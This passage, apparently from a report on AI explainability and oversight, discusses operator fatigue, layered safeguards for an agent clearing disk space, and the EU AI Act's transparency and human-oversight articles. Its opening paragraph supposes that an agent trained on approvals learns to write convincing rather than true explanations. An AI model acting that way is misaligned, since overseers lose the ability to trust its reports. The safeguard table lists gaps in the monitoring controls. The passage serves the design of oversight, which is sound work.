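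Training could make the problem worse if developers treat every approval as a sign that the agent did well. Tired operators approve confident explanations that are easy to skim, so the agent would learn to write more of them, and operators would have even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues do not show that this has happened to an agent in use, but training on people's ratings may already favour convincing explanations over true ones in the same way.

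Explainability can also give false confidence to the people who decide to use a system. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) warns that explainability could become a "check box" that makes a system seem safe and reduces the effort put into teaching people to work with it. Wood thinks explanations are most useful to engineers who design and repair systems, while soldiers mainly need to predict when a system will work and when it will fail. Soldiers can learn this through training without knowing why it works or fails, much as people learn to work with animals.

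This is convincing for the simpler weapons Wood discusses, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, because they follow a few clear rules and a soldier can learn their limits in advance. The limits of an agent that receives open-ended instructions are harder to learn in advance, especially if an update changes its behaviour. Wood's distinction between explaining and predicting is also less sharp than it seems, given the evidence that explanations can improve predictions.

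### Explanation as one safeguard among several

Mitchell and colleagues consider better explanations and logs necessary but insufficient, and propose combining them with other safeguards. Permissions limit what an agent may do without asking. Automated checks test anything that does not need human judgement. Operators then review related actions together, and auditors compare the agent's summaries with the raw log.

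These measures can give operators enough time to read explanations. If permissions and automated checks deal with 95 percent of the 2,000 actions, only 100 remain, and the operator can spend nearly five minutes on each. But nobody looks at the other 1,900, so any mistake in the rules could affect many actions before someone notices.

In the disk-space example, the safeguards might work together like this:

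| Safeguard | What it does | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Blocks deletions in folders that the operator has listed | Important folders that nobody listed |
| Automated check | Confirms that a backup exists before any deletion | A backup that is incomplete or unreadable |
| Explanation | Tells the operator that the agent chose folders only by size | Reasons that the agent leaves out or gets wrong |
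| Independent log | Records which commands ran | Why the agent ran them |
| Power to stop and undo | Halts the agent and restores files from a 30-day archive | Harm that nobody notices within 30 days |

The explanation can reveal a gap in the permissions. An operator who learns that the agent considers only size may realise that it would also delete an important folder missing from the list. Rules and tests cover the dangers someone has already thought of, so an explanation is most valuable when it helps the operator notice a new one.

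Someone also has to check whether the operator is still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest occasionally planting a known error in an agent's output. If the operator misses it, the employer could arrange a break or more training. They also propose measuring whether people spend less time on reviews while approving just as many actions. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. People might also learn to satisfy the measure without doing the review, for instance by leaving it open for five minutes without reading it.

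Nobody has yet tested the full combination. Mitchell and colleagues drew most of their proposals from earlier research on automation and decision-making, but some are new. Real-time oversight may also be impossible in some cases, and Gaube and colleagues think systems in which several agents interact could be one of them, whatever explanations those systems provide. The operator would then have to rely mainly on limits set before the work starts and reviews after it ends.

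### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets separate requirements for people to be able to understand a high-risk AI system and to be able to control it. High-risk systems can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses creditworthiness, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. An agent that clears space on a company's server would probably not be high-risk unless it was part of such a system.

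Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployer, the organisation using it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately (Future of Life Institute, *Article 13*). The system must also come with instructions for use that are complete, correct and clear (RGPD, *Article 13*). The transparency requirement does not prescribe any particular kind of explanation, but explainability techniques can help a provider meet it and can supply some of the information that belongs in the instructions (aai-institute, *Transparency and Provision of Information*).

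Article 14 concerns human oversight. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people assigned to oversight to do five things, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. An explanation of the system's decisions would help with some of these more than others:

| What the person must be able to do | How far an explanation could help |
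|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems | Partly, but the person also needs documentation and a view of the system at work |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Very little, and a persuasive explanation could make the problem worse |
| Interpret its output correctly | A great deal, if the explanation is accurate |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | It can show when this is necessary, but cannot provide the means |
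| Intervene, or stop the system safely | It can show when this is necessary, but cannot provide the means |

On a plain reading, therefore, explanation alone cannot satisfy Article 14. A company would fall short if it gave its staff excellent explanations of a high-risk system but no way to override or stop it, or if it provided a stop button but left its staff unable to interpret what the system was doing. For some systems that identify people remotely by physical features such as faces, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

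The requirement about overreliance, which the Act calls automation bias, is unusual because it concerns a tendency in people. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses too much on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an on-screen warning may make a clerk aware of the bias, but it won't help much if the employer expects the clerk to approve 300 applications a day. The paper also discusses how hard it would be to enforce a requirement that people remain aware of the bias.

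Neither article applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Under *Article 113*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I.

Many existing systems will remain exempt for longer. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the Act will generally cover a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The amendment also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it well enough, but now only have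 to take measures to support that understanding.

The amendment cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the postponement. Systems that conform to these standards will count as meeting the corresponding legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, on how providers manage quality. The Commission is also due to issue guidelines on applying Articles 13 and 14. Until the guidelines and remaining standards appear, providers have little official guidance on how much explanation is enough.
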